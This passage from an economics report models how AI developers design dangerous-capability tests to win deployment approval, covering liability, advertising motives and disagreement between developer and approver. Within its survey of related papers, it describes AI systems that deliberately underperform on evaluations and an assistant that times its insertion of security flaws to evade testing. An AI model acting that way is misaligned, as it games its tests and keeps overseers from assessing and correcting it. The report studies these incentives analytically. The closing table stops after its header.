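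At a prior of 0.7, dangerous models are more common and the balance reverses. The approver accepts a clearance only if the test's accuracy is at least 21/22, about 0.955. The developer wants exactly this accuracy because it gives a 0.318 chance of deployment, compared with 0.3 from a perfect test. The developer's preference switches at a prior of 0.5.

When a model looks safe before testing, the worst test for the developer is one just accurate enough for a flag to block deployment. At a prior of 0.05, a test with an accuracy of up to 19/28, about 0.68, never blocks deployment because even a flag leaves the posterior at or below 0.1. Just above that accuracy, a flag does block deployment, and the test still flags almost a third of harmless models, so the chance of deployment drops from 1 to about 0.66. The chance then rises with accuracy, to 0.86 at an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.95 with a perfect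 test.

A small change in a rule that sets a minimum accuracy could therefore produce a large change in testing. At a prior of 0.05, a minimum of 0.65 would only make the developer run an irrelevant test. With a minimum of 0.7, the developer would prefer a perfect test, because a test that only met the minimum would give it a deployment chance of just 0.68.

If the developer could not achieve an accuracy above 0.7, however, the rule would be a poor trade-off. The developer would lose almost a third of its deployments, while the approver's expected loss per model would fall only from 0.45 to 0.42, because false alarms would offset most of the benefit from catching dangerous models. An accuracy of 0.9 would reduce the expected loss to 0.14.

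The same minimum would make no difference for some other models. At a prior of 0.4, the developer already wants perfect accuracy, and at 0.7 it already wants 0.955. At priors below about 0.045, a test with an accuracy of 0.7 could not change the decision even if it flagged the model. A useful minimum therefore depends on how dangerous the model looks before the test.

Regulating only the miss rate would be worse, because a test that flags every model has a miss rate of zero but provides no information. An approver with a prior of 0.05 would rationally ignore its flags. A rule must also limit false alarms, or set a minimum for how far a flag must move the posterior.

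### Repeated and hidden tests

The developer can get around the equal-accuracy restriction by running a test repeatedly and choosing when to stop, even if the approver sees every result. Suppose the developer faces the prior of 0.4 and runs a test with an accuracy of 6/7 until clearances outnumber flags by one. If the errors are independent, a harmless model will eventually reach that point, while a dangerous one has a 1/6 chance of ever reaching it. These error rates equal those of the best unrestricted test.

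A developer can get most of the gain with three runs. If the first run clears the model, the developer stops testing and deploys. If the first run flags it, the developer can still deploy by getting two clearances in a row. The overall chance of deployment is 0.641, compared with 0.6 under a perfect test. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each run does not prevent this unless the rule also fixes the number of runs in advance.

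In practice, repeating a test is less useful to the developer because the errors are rarely independent. If a prompt fails to draw out an ability once, it may well fail every time, so repeated clearances should persuade a careful approver less than the calculation implies.

Secrecy changes the design of the test more than its overall effect. Arieli and Stewart find that private testing need not leave the sender worse off, provided that the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a punishing action that the sender never prefers to the actions it is aiming for. Refusing deployment is such an action here.

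If the chance of another attempt is even, as in the buyer example, each attempt must have a miss rate of 1/11 for the total miss rate to reach 1/6 at a prior of 0.4. An outsider who compared only the miss rates of single runs would think the secretive developer used the stronger test.

Dai and colleagues identified a problem with secret tests, but it does not arise with a single threshold, for the same reason it did not affect the prosecutor.

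### The nearest published models of AI testing

Several papers apply related theory to AI, but most treat the AI system as the strategic party. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) calls for applying methods from mechanism and information design to evaluation. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules when participants know things the rule-maker does not.

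Their main example is a coding assistant that is tested 1,000 times and, if deployed, used 10,000 times. The company deploys it only if it never inserts a security flaw during testing. A misaligned assistant that inserted flaws 1% of the time, regardless of the tests, would have a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. But an assistant that chose its behaviour strategically, and could not distinguish tests from real use, would insert flaws about once in 1,000 tasks. It would pass 37% of the time and then insert about ten flaws in real use. If it could recognise every test, it would always pass. This example concerns misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals that the developer did not intend, but capability tests have the same problem. A given set of tests can have very different miss rates depending on how the model behaves, so a developer may in good faith disclose a miss rate that is badly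 wrong.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats AI companies' safety frameworks as rules that turn evaluation scores into permissions. It assumes that an AI system can hide an ability but cannot fake one. In its stylised example, evaluation works perfectly if more capable systems have goals closer to those of humans, because the rule can then give more freedom to systems that score higher. If more capable systems are more misaligned, the rule's designer would like to restrict high scorers, but capable systems can avoid the restrictions by scoring low. Evaluation then achieves no more than applying the same limit to every system. A deployment threshold restricts high scorers, so it would be vulnerable if models did deliberately underperform.

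Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, calculates how much an AI agent would underperform when its score affects later deployment. An agent with ability η chooses a score of

η − δBων,

or zero if that is negative. Here B is the value it places on deployment, δ is the weight it gives to the future, ω is the probability that the score is revealed for use in the decision, and ν is how much each point reduces the chance of deployment. If η is 0.8 and the deduction is 0.3, the agent scores 0.5. Doubling ω lowers its score to 0.2. The evaluation is the same throughout, and only its use has changed.

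In Tian's example, an approver who knew the deduction could add it back to any positive score and recover the agent's ability, so the result is less damaging to testing than it first appears. But the approver would need to know how much the agent values deployment, which nobody can reliably measure.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI system as the sender in Bayesian persuasion. A human tries to guess a string of bits, while the AI wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. When the AI chooses its best way of revealing information, the human scores at most 3/2 of what they would score from the prior alone. If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing. The approver gains nothing from the developer's best test for the same reason, but with only one uncertain fact. In an example with six correlated bits, the human's score rises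 by about 26%. This suggests that an approver might learn something useful when one report covers several related capabilities, though the paper's model does not include deployment thresholds.

Two other papers model the developer as the strategic party. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) lets the developer choose between a full release and a trial with a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to produce information about harms. The developer's choices are not socially optimal because it does not fully account for harm to others. The paper proposes that a regulator first decide whether to require a trial and then, after seeing the results, whether to permit a wider release. In this model, the developer chooses how much to test and itself learns from the result, rather than designing a test to persuade someone else.

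Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory that already has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps others defend themselves, but it may also reveal the laboratory's progress and lead a rival to speed up. Laboratories that are further ahead have more to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. The test is fixed in Ding's model, but a developer that anticipated the same losses when designing a test would have a further reason to avoid finding such evidence.

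### Predictions that evidence could contradict

The threshold model leads to several predictions about developers that care only about obtaining permission:

- When a model already looks safe enough to deploy, its developer will run no test that could block deployment. It may run weaker tests and publish the results.
- Just above the threshold, developers will choose weak tests. They will choose stronger ones, with more thorough elicitation, as models look more dangerous or approvers become stricter.
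- Developers will work harder to eliminate false alarms than misses. They will re-examine flags more often than clearances, and a flag that survives will be strong evidence of danger.
- Clearances will leave the approver only just willing to deploy. Large safety margins will be rare unless the approver can order further tests or is committed to a stricter standard.
- If tests have similar error rates in both directions, developers of safe-looking models will choose either irrelevant tests or very accurate ones. They will avoid moderately accurate tests whose flags would block deployment.

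The second prediction is weak evidence on its own, because a developer that cared only about safety might also test more thoroughly as its models became more worrying. Developers with these two motives would behave most differently near the threshold. If testing is costly, a developer acting in the approver's interest would spend heavily there, because information is most valuable when the decision is close, while a developer that wants only permission would spend little.

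Checking this prediction requires estimates of the prior and the threshold, which developers do not publish. The previous model's results could roughly indicate the prior, and past release decisions could narrow the range for the threshold. Miss rates are harder to estimate, but outsiders can compare the number of attempts, the tools provided and the use of fine-tuning. If developers regularly and voluntarily ran strong tests on models that approvers would have let through anyway, getting permission to deploy could not be their only motive.

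## How a motive to advertise capability changes the preferred test

Developers also gain from being seen as capable. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), investors, foundations and government agencies consider scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, when they allocate money. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as a marketing tool. OpenAI, for example, advertised its o3 model in late 2024 with a result on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

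The advertising payoff is what a developer gains when customers, investors or governments believe that its model is capable. To add this payoff to the threshold model, suppose at first that these audiences value the same ability that the approver fears. This is roughly true in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers both want to find software flaws. The developer still earns 1 for permission to deploy, and now also earns an amount that rises with the posterior μ.

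The approver and the audience see the same public result, so they hold the same posterior. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their method extends to several receivers in this case. At each posterior, we add up the sender's utility from all receivers, then take the concave closure of the total. We derive the results below from their theorem, using illustrative numbers and a deployment threshold t of 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

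### The shape of the payoff matters more than its size

Suppose there are many customers, and each buys once the probability μ that the model is capable reaches that customer's threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the advertising payoff is linear in μ and equals bμ, where b is the developer's gain when every customer buys.

An advertising payoff that is linear in the posterior does not affect the choice of test. Posteriors average to the prior under every test, so advertising adds bμ0 to the developer's expected payoff whichever test it chooses. At a prior of 0.4 with b = 1, it adds 0.4 with no test, with a fully revealing test, and with Test A, the lenient test that misses 1/6 of dangerous models and has no false alarms. The choice would be the same if b were 100, so a developer can care a great deal about its reputation and still test as if it cared only about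 permission.

If most customers are hard to convince, the payoff is convex in the posterior μ. With a payoff of bμ², for example, only a quarter of customers buy at a posterior of 0.5. The developer then gains from spreading the posteriors out, but it also wants to keep some of them at t or below so that it can deploy.

To see which effect wins, compare two heights at t. The payoff curve has a height of 1 + bt² there. The straight line between the ends of the curve, (0, 1) and (1, b), has a height of 1 + (b − 1)t. The line is higher if

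b > 1/(1 − t),

which is 1.11 at t = 0.1. A fully revealing test is then best at every prior.

Below that value of b, the concave closure bends at t. For priors above t, the best posteriors are t and 1, so the developer facing a prior of 0.4 still chooses Test A. For priors below t, the best posteriors are 0 and t. At a prior of 0.05, the test that produces these posteriors flags every dangerous model and 47% of the harmless ones. A flag raises the posterior only to 0.1, so the approver still permits deployment. With b = 1, this test raises the developer's expected payoff only from 1.0025 to 1.005.

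If most customers are easy to convince, the payoff is concave and can make testing weaker. With a payoff of b(2μ − μ²), for example, three quarters of customers buy at a posterior of 0.5. Once b exceeds 1/(1 − t)², or about 1.23, the developer no longer wants a flag to prove that the model has the capability. The best posterior after a flag is t + 1/√b, which is 0.6 when b = 4. At a prior of 0.4, the best test then catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 40% of harmless ones. At priors above 0.6, the developer wants no test at all, because it could lose more by making customers doubt the capability than it could gain by making them certain of it.

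### A large enough prize reverses the best test

Suppose instead that everyone in the audience has the same bar, s, or that the audience is a single investor or government agency with one large contract to award. The developer wins a prize H if the posterior is at least s and nothing otherwise. The payoff curve is then 1 up to t, 0 between t and s, and H from s up.

When the prior is above t, a prize below 1 doesn't change the developer's best test. A flag now has some value, but a clearance is worth more, so the developer still wants to clear as many models as the approver will accept.

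A prize above 1 makes a flag worth more than a clearance. The developer then wants to flag as many models as the audience will accept, so it misses no dangerous ones and adds harmless ones until the posterior after a flag falls to s. The false-alarm rate that achieves this is

f = μ0(1 − s) / [s(1 − μ0)].

When s = 0.8 and H = 2, the best test for 300 models with a prior of 0.4 flags all 120 dangerous models and 30 of the 180 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1/6. The posterior for a flagged model is 120/150, or 0.8. The developer gets permission to deploy the unflagged half of the models and wins the prize for the flagged half, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. The expected payoff would be 1.4 under full revelation and 1.33 under Test A.

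| Prior | Best test without a prize | Best test with a prize of 2 | Payoff with a prize: no test | Full revelation | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No informative test needed | No misses, 1.3% false alarms | 1 | 1.05 | 1.0625 |
| 0.20 | 44% misses, no false alarms | No misses, 6% false alarms | 0 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | 17% misses, no false alarms | No misses, 17% false alarms | 0 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
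| 0.60 | 7% misses, no false alarms | No misses, 38% false alarms | 0 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | 2.8% misses, no false alarms | No informative test needed | 2 | 1.80 | 2 |

With a motive to advertise, the developer chooses weaker tests as models look more dangerous, the opposite of what it does without that motive. At a prior of 0.05, it could deploy without any test, but it chooses a nearly perfect one and accepts a 6% chance that the approver will block deployment. At 0.8 or above, the audience is already convinced, so further testing could only change its mind. At a prior of 0.9, a fully revealing test would lower the developer's expected payoff from 2 to 1.9.

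With a prize above 1, the developer runs the same test for a strict approver as for a lax one, as long as t stays below s, because the formula for f does not include the deployment threshold. Without advertising, a stricter approver gets a stronger test.

The approver benefits from the reversal, since its total loss across the 300 models, on the earlier scale, falls from 180 with Test A to 30. The audience now gains nothing from the test. A bar of 0.8 implies that paying for an incapable model is four times as bad for the audience as overlooking a capable one. The audience therefore loses 120 without a test, by overlooking 120 capable models, and the same amount with the test, by paying for 30 incapable ones (30 × 4 = 120).

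When the prize H is close to 1, small changes in it matter greatly to the approver but hardly at all to the developer. At a prior of 0.4 and a prize of 0.9, the developer's payoff is 0.967 under Test A and 0.950 under the reversed test, so it prefers Test A. At a prize of 1.1, the payoffs are 1.033 and 1.050, so it prefers the reversed test. A modest rise in what investors will pay could therefore cut the approver's loss by five sixths, but the developer gains so little by switching that the cost of running a better test could easily outweigh the gain.

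The prize also makes the developer try harder to draw out the model's ability. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, a developer that wants only permission stops after nine. With a prize of 2, another attempt can turn a clearance worth 1 into a flag worth 2, so the developer would continue as long as the likely gain justified the effort. It would also accept grading that counted some failures as successes, as long as a flag still convinced the audience, and it would re-examine clearances more often than flags.

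Thorough elicitation does not show whether a developer wants to advertise its model's capability or cares only about safety, because either kind of developer would make many attempts. The way a developer handles false alarms might show the difference, since one that cared only about safety would remove any it could easily remove, while one that wanted to advertise would keep some of them.

### Who pays the prize and what they see

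The reversal requires someone to pay for a model that the approver has blocked. Investors might, because evidence about one model is also evidence about the company's next one, but ordinary customers cannot buy a model that nobody may use. If the whole advertising payoff depended on deployment, a posterior above t would earn the developer nothing, and the best test for priors above t would stay the same whatever the payoff's shape. Releasing a model only to approved organisations, as with Anthropic's Mythos models, is an intermediate case because some customers can still pay.

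The developer's preferred test also depends on whether the approver and the audience see the same evidence. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) notes that a sender generally does better if it can give different receivers different information. With the prior at 0.4 and the prize at 2, the developer would like to show the approver only Test A and investors only the reversed test. Its payoff would then be 0.667 + 1 = 1.667, compared with 1.5 when both see the same result.

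However, deployment is public, so investors can often infer what the approver saw. This limits the developer's expected payoff to about 1.57, but the approver still gains nothing from its own test. Requiring that approvers see everything investors see would return the developer's payoff to 1.5, a drop of less than 5%, and cut the approver's loss from 180 to 30. Few ways of improving the approver's information would take so little from the developer.

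An older literature in finance also considers one signal with two audiences. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, study a firm whose financing contract is visible both to investors and to an outsider, such as a competitor, whose reaction affects the firm's profit. They find that the reasonable equilibria are those that maximise the firm's expected gross profit, calculated before it learns its private information. What investors learn can therefore depend on how the competitor would respond. Unlike the developer here, their firm already knows its private information when it chooses what to show.

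### How a general benchmark can reveal danger

Most advertising is about general capability, such as skill in mathematics or programming, and a developer might hope to prove this without saying anything about danger. The two are hard to separate if models with one tend to have the other. Suppose that before any test,

- the model is capable and dangerous with probability 0.3,
- it is capable but not dangerous with probability 0.2, and
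- it is neither with probability 0.5.

Let the approver's threshold t be 0.35. The prior probability of danger is 0.3, so the approver would permit deployment without a test. The developer then publishes a benchmark that measures general capability perfectly and contains no dangerous tasks. Half the time the score is high, which raises the probability of danger to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the approver blocks deployment. The benchmark halves the chance of deployment because its score provides information about danger.

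If the advertising payoff is linear in the probability that the model is capable, the developer gains no advertising benefit on average from this benchmark and loses half its deployments. If the developer instead receives a prize G when an audience is certain that the model is capable, its expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5G with the benchmark and 1 if it publishes nothing. The benchmark is therefore worth running only if G exceeds 1.

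Adding a dangerous-capability test can restore much of the lost chance of deployment. After a high benchmark score, the prior probability that the model has the dangerous capability is 0.6, and the developer's best test has a miss rate of about 0.36 and no false alarms. It clears 62% of the high-scoring models, which brings the overall chance of deployment back to 0.81. With this test available, the benchmark is worth running whenever G exceeds about 0.38. A motive to advertise general capability can therefore lead a developer to test for danger in a model that the approver would otherwise have approved.

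A developer that wants to advertise capability without having deployment blocked could also do well with a noisy benchmark, such as an easy one that most models pass. Suppose the audience rewards the developer if it is at least 55% sure that the model is capable. A benchmark that gives a high score to every capable model and to 82% of the others would earn the reward 91% of the time. A high score would raise the probability of danger only to 0.33, so the approver would never block deployment.

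How much a real benchmark leaks depends on how often capable models are also dangerous. In the example, leakage would stop affecting deployment if no more than 35% of capable models were dangerous, instead of 60%. Developers act as though capability and danger are somewhat connected. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting dangerous-capability tests to give warning while a model is still some distance short of a capability threshold, measured in months or in "effective compute", a general measure of the scale of training. A buffer in effective compute makes sense only if dangerous abilities tend to grow with scale, but using one does not show how closely a benchmark score tracks any particular danger.

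### Why sellers often prefer to reveal everything or nothing

*Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination* (Lewis and Sappington, 1994) considers a seller that can help buyers learn how much they would like its product. Buyers who learn that they like the product will pay more, but they may keep some of the benefit for themselves. In a variety of settings, the seller does best by giving buyers either the best available information or none.

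A seller can earn less when buyers have a partly informative trial than when they have perfect information or none. Suppose each buyer will turn out to value a product at $10 or $2, with equal probability, and does not know which. Without information, everyone is willing to pay $6, so the seller earns $6 per buyer. With perfect information, the seller charges $10, sells to half the buyers and earns $5 per buyer. A trial that is right 75% of the time leaves half the buyers willing to pay $8 and half willing to pay $4, so the seller earns $4 per buyer at either price. Production costs can make perfect information more profitable than none. If each unit costs $4 to supply, the seller makes a profit of $3 per buyer with perfect information and $2 with none.

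Johnson and Myatt (2006) generalize this result in *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*. Information about a product makes buyers differ more in what they are willing to pay, which rotates the demand curve. In many settings, profit is a U-shaped function of this spread, so a seller does best with either a small spread, serving a mass market, or a large one, serving a niche of enthusiasts. A developer selling a general assistant to everyone might therefore want customers to learn less about the model's strengths than a developer selling an expensive specialist model would.

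Kamenica and Gentzkow solve a simple version of Lewis and Sappington's problem and get a different answer. They fix the price and let the firm choose any signal. If a buyer would not buy based on prior beliefs alone, the firm offers a partly informative trial, which leaves the buyer either certain that the product is not for them or just willing to buy. The reversed capability test similarly leaves the audience either certain that the model lacks the ability or just willing to pay the prize. Lewis and Sappington let the seller adjust its price but restrict it to a limited family of signals, so either difference could help explain why they find extremes.

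The comparison with AI testing is loose because these models are mainly about how well a product matches an individual buyer's tastes, while a capability test concerns a single fact about the AI model that matters to everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a shared prior is more natural when the unknown is the match than when it is the product's overall quality. A developer may well know more about its AI model's overall quality than its customers do. If so, customers could take a missing score as a bad sign, and the developer might publish benchmarks even when a shared prior would make withholding them the better choice.

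### When developers influence the benchmark

So far the developer has chosen a test and the audience has known exactly how it works. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, look at public benchmarks that firms can influence. In their model, a system's score is

score = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is its true quality, ξ is systematic bias and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, so a more valid benchmark has less noise. An item adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and it adds less if developers have trained on it or optimised for its format. A fixed benchmark therefore becomes less informative as models improve.

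A firm can work to increase the weight of benchmark items that suit its own system. Suppose a model gets 80% on programming questions and 40% on legal ones. If each set makes up half the benchmark, the model scores 60%. If programming makes up 70%, it scores 68% without having improved. The firm can also influence which abilities the benchmark includes, which failures it leaves out and when it retires an unfavourable set of questions. Esposito and Zhang conclude that firms will put more effort into this when more depends on the scores and when the benchmark's designers are easier to influence.

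The conclusion is plausible, but the formal argument has a gap. In the equations, the weights affect the benchmark's validity but do not enter the score directly, yet the proof assumes without showing it that extra weight on favourable items raises the firm's score. One could repair this by letting influence increase the bias ξ.

Their firms also earn rewards that depend directly on the score, whereas a rational audience would correct for any bias it knew about. An investor who knew about the change in weights would subtract the 8 points. This manipulation therefore helps the developer only when the audience does not know about it or cannot estimate its size. In those cases, the developer could get more than the concave closure allows.

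A developer that wanted both permission and publicity would try to build a benchmark that tests abilities customers value and omits those that alarm approvers. Leakage limits how well this can work, since strong results can raise approvers' estimate of the probability of danger even when the benchmark contains no dangerous tasks.

Keeping a test's questions secret need not make manipulation easier. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between publishing a benchmark's items, which helps developers optimise for them, and publishing its procedures, such as how the designers chose items and checked for leaks into training data. In their model, publishing items reduces validity and publishing procedures increases it. This distinction fits the persuasion model well, because the audience needs to know how often a test errs, not see the questions.

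Good benchmarks may be scarce even without manipulation. A private producer that captures only a share α of a benchmark's social value will invest too little in its validity. If α is 0.3, the producer stops when an extra dollar of spending still creates $3.33 of value for society. Hard items are also expensive because few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang report data on more than 1,000 professionals who do training and evaluation work through the company micro1. On average, they earn about 15 to 25% more an hour than in their main jobs, but those doing routine tasks earn almost no premium. Controlling for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports their claim that the relevant skill is scarce, but it does not measure the social value of good benchmarks.

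The advertising motive can partly offset this underinvestment. To raise an audience's belief that a model has the capability from 0.05 to 0.8, a flag must be 76 times as likely if the model has it as if it doesn't. A benchmark that most models pass cannot provide such evidence, so a developer seeking the prize from a low prior has a reason to pay for harder and more valid tests. That reason disappears once the audience's belief reaches 0.8, when an approver would have most cause to worry about the model.

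## How liability, disagreement and uncertainty change the preferred test

The threshold model assumes that a developer loses nothing when a dangerous model does harm, shares the approver's prior, knows the deployment threshold t and tests for free. Real developers probably violate all four assumptions. Some violations change the developer's preferred test from no test to a perfect one, while others have little effect. As before, results without a named source are this report's own derivations and use illustrative numbers, and t is 0.1 unless stated otherwise. The advertising payoff is zero.

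### Liability for harm

Suppose the developer still gains 1 from deployment but loses L if the deployed model has the dangerous capability. L is an expected loss, so it accounts for the chance that no harm occurs or that nobody traces the harm to the developer.

A miss lets the developer deploy a dangerous model, so it is now worth 1 − L to the developer instead of 1. If L is below 1, the developer still gains from every miss that the approver will accept, so its best test does not change. At a prior of 0.4, it still chooses Test A, which has a miss rate of 1/6. If L is above 1, the developer loses from every miss. It never wanted false alarms either, so a fully revealing test is best at every prior and for every deployment threshold.

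The payoff curve leads to the same result. It falls from 1 at a posterior of 0 to 1 − Lt at the threshold t, then drops to 0. The straight line between the ends of the curve has height 1 − t there, so it lies on or above the curve exactly when L is at least 1.

The change is most striking for models that already look safe. Without liability, the developer would avoid any test that could block deployment of such a model. With L = 2 and a prior of 0.05, the developer's expected payoff is 0.90 without a test and 0.95 with a fully revealing one.

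A developer will want to know whether its model is dangerous at a much lower level of liability than would make it safe to let the developer decide on its own releases. A developer that needed nobody's permission would deploy whenever the probability of danger was below 1/L, so the liability L would have to reach 10 before it applied the approver's standard of 0.1.

Tests are rarely perfect, though, and false alarms weaken the effect. Suppose the only available test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. At a prior of 0.05, it would block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones out of every 100 models tested. The developer would run it only if L exceeded about 3.1.

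L may also be smaller than the damages alone suggest. If a dangerous model leads to traceable harm one time in ten, damages must exceed ten times the gain from deployment for L to exceed 1. Few companies could pay ten times what they gain from a major product. If damages cannot exceed the developer's gain from deployment, L cannot exceed 1, and liability has no effect on the preferred test.

### Trial releases in a model of AI regulation

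Guerreiro and colleagues study liability in their model of trial releases to a limited number of users. A planner counts all the harm a release does to the population, but the developer counts only the part it bears itself.

The developer therefore skips some trials that the planner would run. Both release the product to everyone at once if the expected harm is below a cut-off, but the developer's cut-off is higher. A developer that suffers none of the harm never runs a trial of a product that customers are willing to buy.

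When the risk is high enough for both to run a trial, however, the developer's trial is larger than the planner's, because the trial harms outsiders and the developer ignores most of that harm. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users. If the ratio of a trial's benefits to its drawbacks is twice as high in the developer's view as in the planner's, the developer will enrol four times as many people, unless either trial is already large enough to guarantee an answer. So developers in this model test too rarely and, when they do test, on too many people. The finding that they test on too many people does not apply to most dangerous-capability tests, which expose few outsiders to harm.

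Guerreiro and colleagues prove that making the developer pay for all the harm to others makes it choose as the planner would, provided that the two share the same beliefs. An optimistic developer expects to pay less and takes more risk, and one that considers harm impossible is not deterred at all. A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs. But the developer would pay less tax if it seemed pessimistic, so it would have a reason to misreport them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer compulsory trials to taxes.

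Guerreiro and colleagues also analyse liability payments capped at the developer's sales revenue. Even with shared beliefs, a developer whose liability is capped this way may release a product immediately when a trial would be better for society. Insurance could weaken liability in a similar way if premiums did not depend on testing. They note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies, which would leave more of the cost with the developer.

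In the threshold model, the effect of optimism depends on what the developer is optimistic about. If it merely doubts that its model has the dangerous capability, full revelation is still best when L > 1, because a miss would be a loss, but it expects the test to prevent few misses. With a prior of 0.02 and L = 2, a perfect test is worth only 0.02 to a developer that could deploy without one, so even a modest testing cost would deter it.

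A developer's optimism about the consequences of a capability is more damaging. Suppose damages would be five times the gain from deployment. An approver who thinks a dangerous model would cause harm half the time would calculate L as 2.5 and expect the developer to want a perfect test. But a developer who thinks it would cause harm only one time in ten would calculate L as 0.5 and still prefer Test A.

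### What each side expects a test to do

Developers and approvers can also disagree when there is no liability. Suppose the developer's prior is 0.02 and the approver's is 0.4. Each knows the other's prior but does not treat it as evidence, as when two experts have the same data but different theories.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that each side expects a more informative test to bring the other side's belief closer, on average, to the prior that it holds itself. The developer expects a fully revealing test to lower the approver's belief from 0.4 to 0.02 on average, and the approver expects it to raise the developer's from 0.02 to 0.4, so both expect the test to reduce their disagreement.

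To see why, imagine that the approver learns a noisy version of a result first and the exact result afterwards. The approver does not expect the exact result to change its estimated probability of danger on average. The developer still thinks danger is less likely than the approver does, so it expects the exact result to be more reassuring than the approver expects, and therefore to lower the approver's estimate. This holds after every noisy result, so it also holds on average.

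The table applies the theorem to the earlier tests and adds the chance of deployment, which the theorem does not cover.

| Test | Approver's average posterior, as the developer expects it | Developer's average posterior, as the approver expects it | Chance of deployment, as the developer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Test A, with 40% of flags turned into clearances | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
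| Test A | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.983 |
| Fully revealing | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.980 |

A developer that needs to get the approver's belief below a threshold cannot rely on how far a test moves that belief on average. The noisier version of Test A moves it a long way on average but never gets the model deployed, because a clearance leaves the approver's belief at 0.25, which is still too high for deployment. The fully revealing test moves the belief furthest, but Test A gives a slightly higher chance of deployment.

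The gap is even clearer if the approver's prior is 0.09. The developer, whose prior is 0.02, expects a perfect test to make the approver less worried on average. But the approver would permit deployment without a test, so testing would only lower the developer's estimated chance of deployment from 1 to 0.98.

The theorem needs further conditions on the priors and the test when there are more than two possible levels of danger. Suppose a model's ability could be harmless, moderate or severe. The developer is almost sure that it is harmless, while the approver is almost sure that it is moderate or severe. The developer would expect a test that reveals only whether the ability is moderate to come back negative. The approver would then conclude that the ability was severe. Kartik and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that one side can expect a test to move the other side's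 beliefs further from its own.

### How much disagreement changes the choice

Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara (2016) solved the persuasion problem for senders and receivers with different priors. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, describes their method as a translation of beliefs, after which the usual concave closure gives the answer. The translation is possible because both sides see the same result. In the two-state case, the formula that Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) credit to them in *Costly Persuasion* becomes

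developer's odds = approver's odds × (developer's prior odds / approver's prior odds).

If the developer's prior is 0.02 and the approver's is 0.4, the last factor is about 1/33. A clearance from Test A that lowers the approver's probability to 0.1 then lowers the developer's to about 0.003.

The developer's best test is still Test A, because false alarms would still prevent deployments, misses would still allow more of them, and the highest miss rate that the approver will accept depends only on the approver's prior and threshold. But the developer's prior affects how much it values the misses. When both priors are 0.4, blurring a perfect test into Test A raises the expected chance of clearance by 0.067. When the developer's prior is 0.02, the same blurring raises it by only 0.003, because the developer thinks it has almost no dangerous models for the test to miss.

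An optimistic developer that has to test at all therefore has little reason to resist a perfect test. A small reputational benefit from rigour, or the difficulty of designing a test with exactly the right flaws, would be enough to make it prefer the perfect one. It would also pay more for a convincing test than a less optimistic developer would. If a test costs 70% of the gain from deployment, no test is worthwhile for a developer with a prior of 0.4, but one with a prior of 0.02 would still run Test A or a perfect test.

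Pessimism has the opposite effect. A developer with a prior of 0.8, facing the same approver, whose prior is 0.4, would gain 0.133 from the blurring. Developers that privately consider their models dangerous have the most to gain from a flawed test.

Disagreement matters more if the approver can grant partial permission. Suppose it lifts restrictions in proportion to its belief that the model is safe, so that the developer's payoff is 1 − μ. With a shared prior, every test gives the same expected payoff. If the developer's prior probability of danger is 0.02 and the approver's is 0.4, the developer expects 0.60 from no test, 0.885 from Test A and 0.98 from full revelation, so it wants the strongest test available. If the developer were more worried than the approver, it would want no test.

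Kartik and colleagues extend the second result to payoffs that are concave in the receiver's expectation. A sender with such a payoff prefers weaker tests when facing a more favourable receiver, though with more than two states this again requires their extra conditions. Without those conditions, Alonso and Câmara found that when the sender and receiver disagree, some test almost always benefits the sender, even where a sender with a concave payoff and a shared prior would choose none.

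### When the developer cannot predict the threshold

A developer may not know t, the highest level of suspicion its approver will tolerate. Its expected payoff at a posterior μ is then the probability that t is at least μ. If approvers are mostly lenient and this probability is 1 − μ², the payoff curve is concave and the developer does best without a test. At a prior of 0.4, the chance of deployment is 0.84 without a test and 0.60 with full revelation. If approvers are mostly strict and the probability is (1 − μ)², the curve is convex and full revelation is best. At the same prior, the chance of deployment is still 0.60 with full revelation but only 0.36 without a test.

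The lenient case is hard to believe for severe harms, because three quarters of those approvers have thresholds above 0.5, meaning they would rather deploy a dangerous model than hold back a harmless one. More realistically, the developer knows the threshold is low but not exactly how low. The next table compares three beliefs, each with an average threshold of 0.1. In the second and third rows, every value in the range is equally likely.

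| Developer's belief about t | Best test at a prior of 0.05 | Miss rate of the best test at a prior of 0.4 | Chance of deployment at a prior of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
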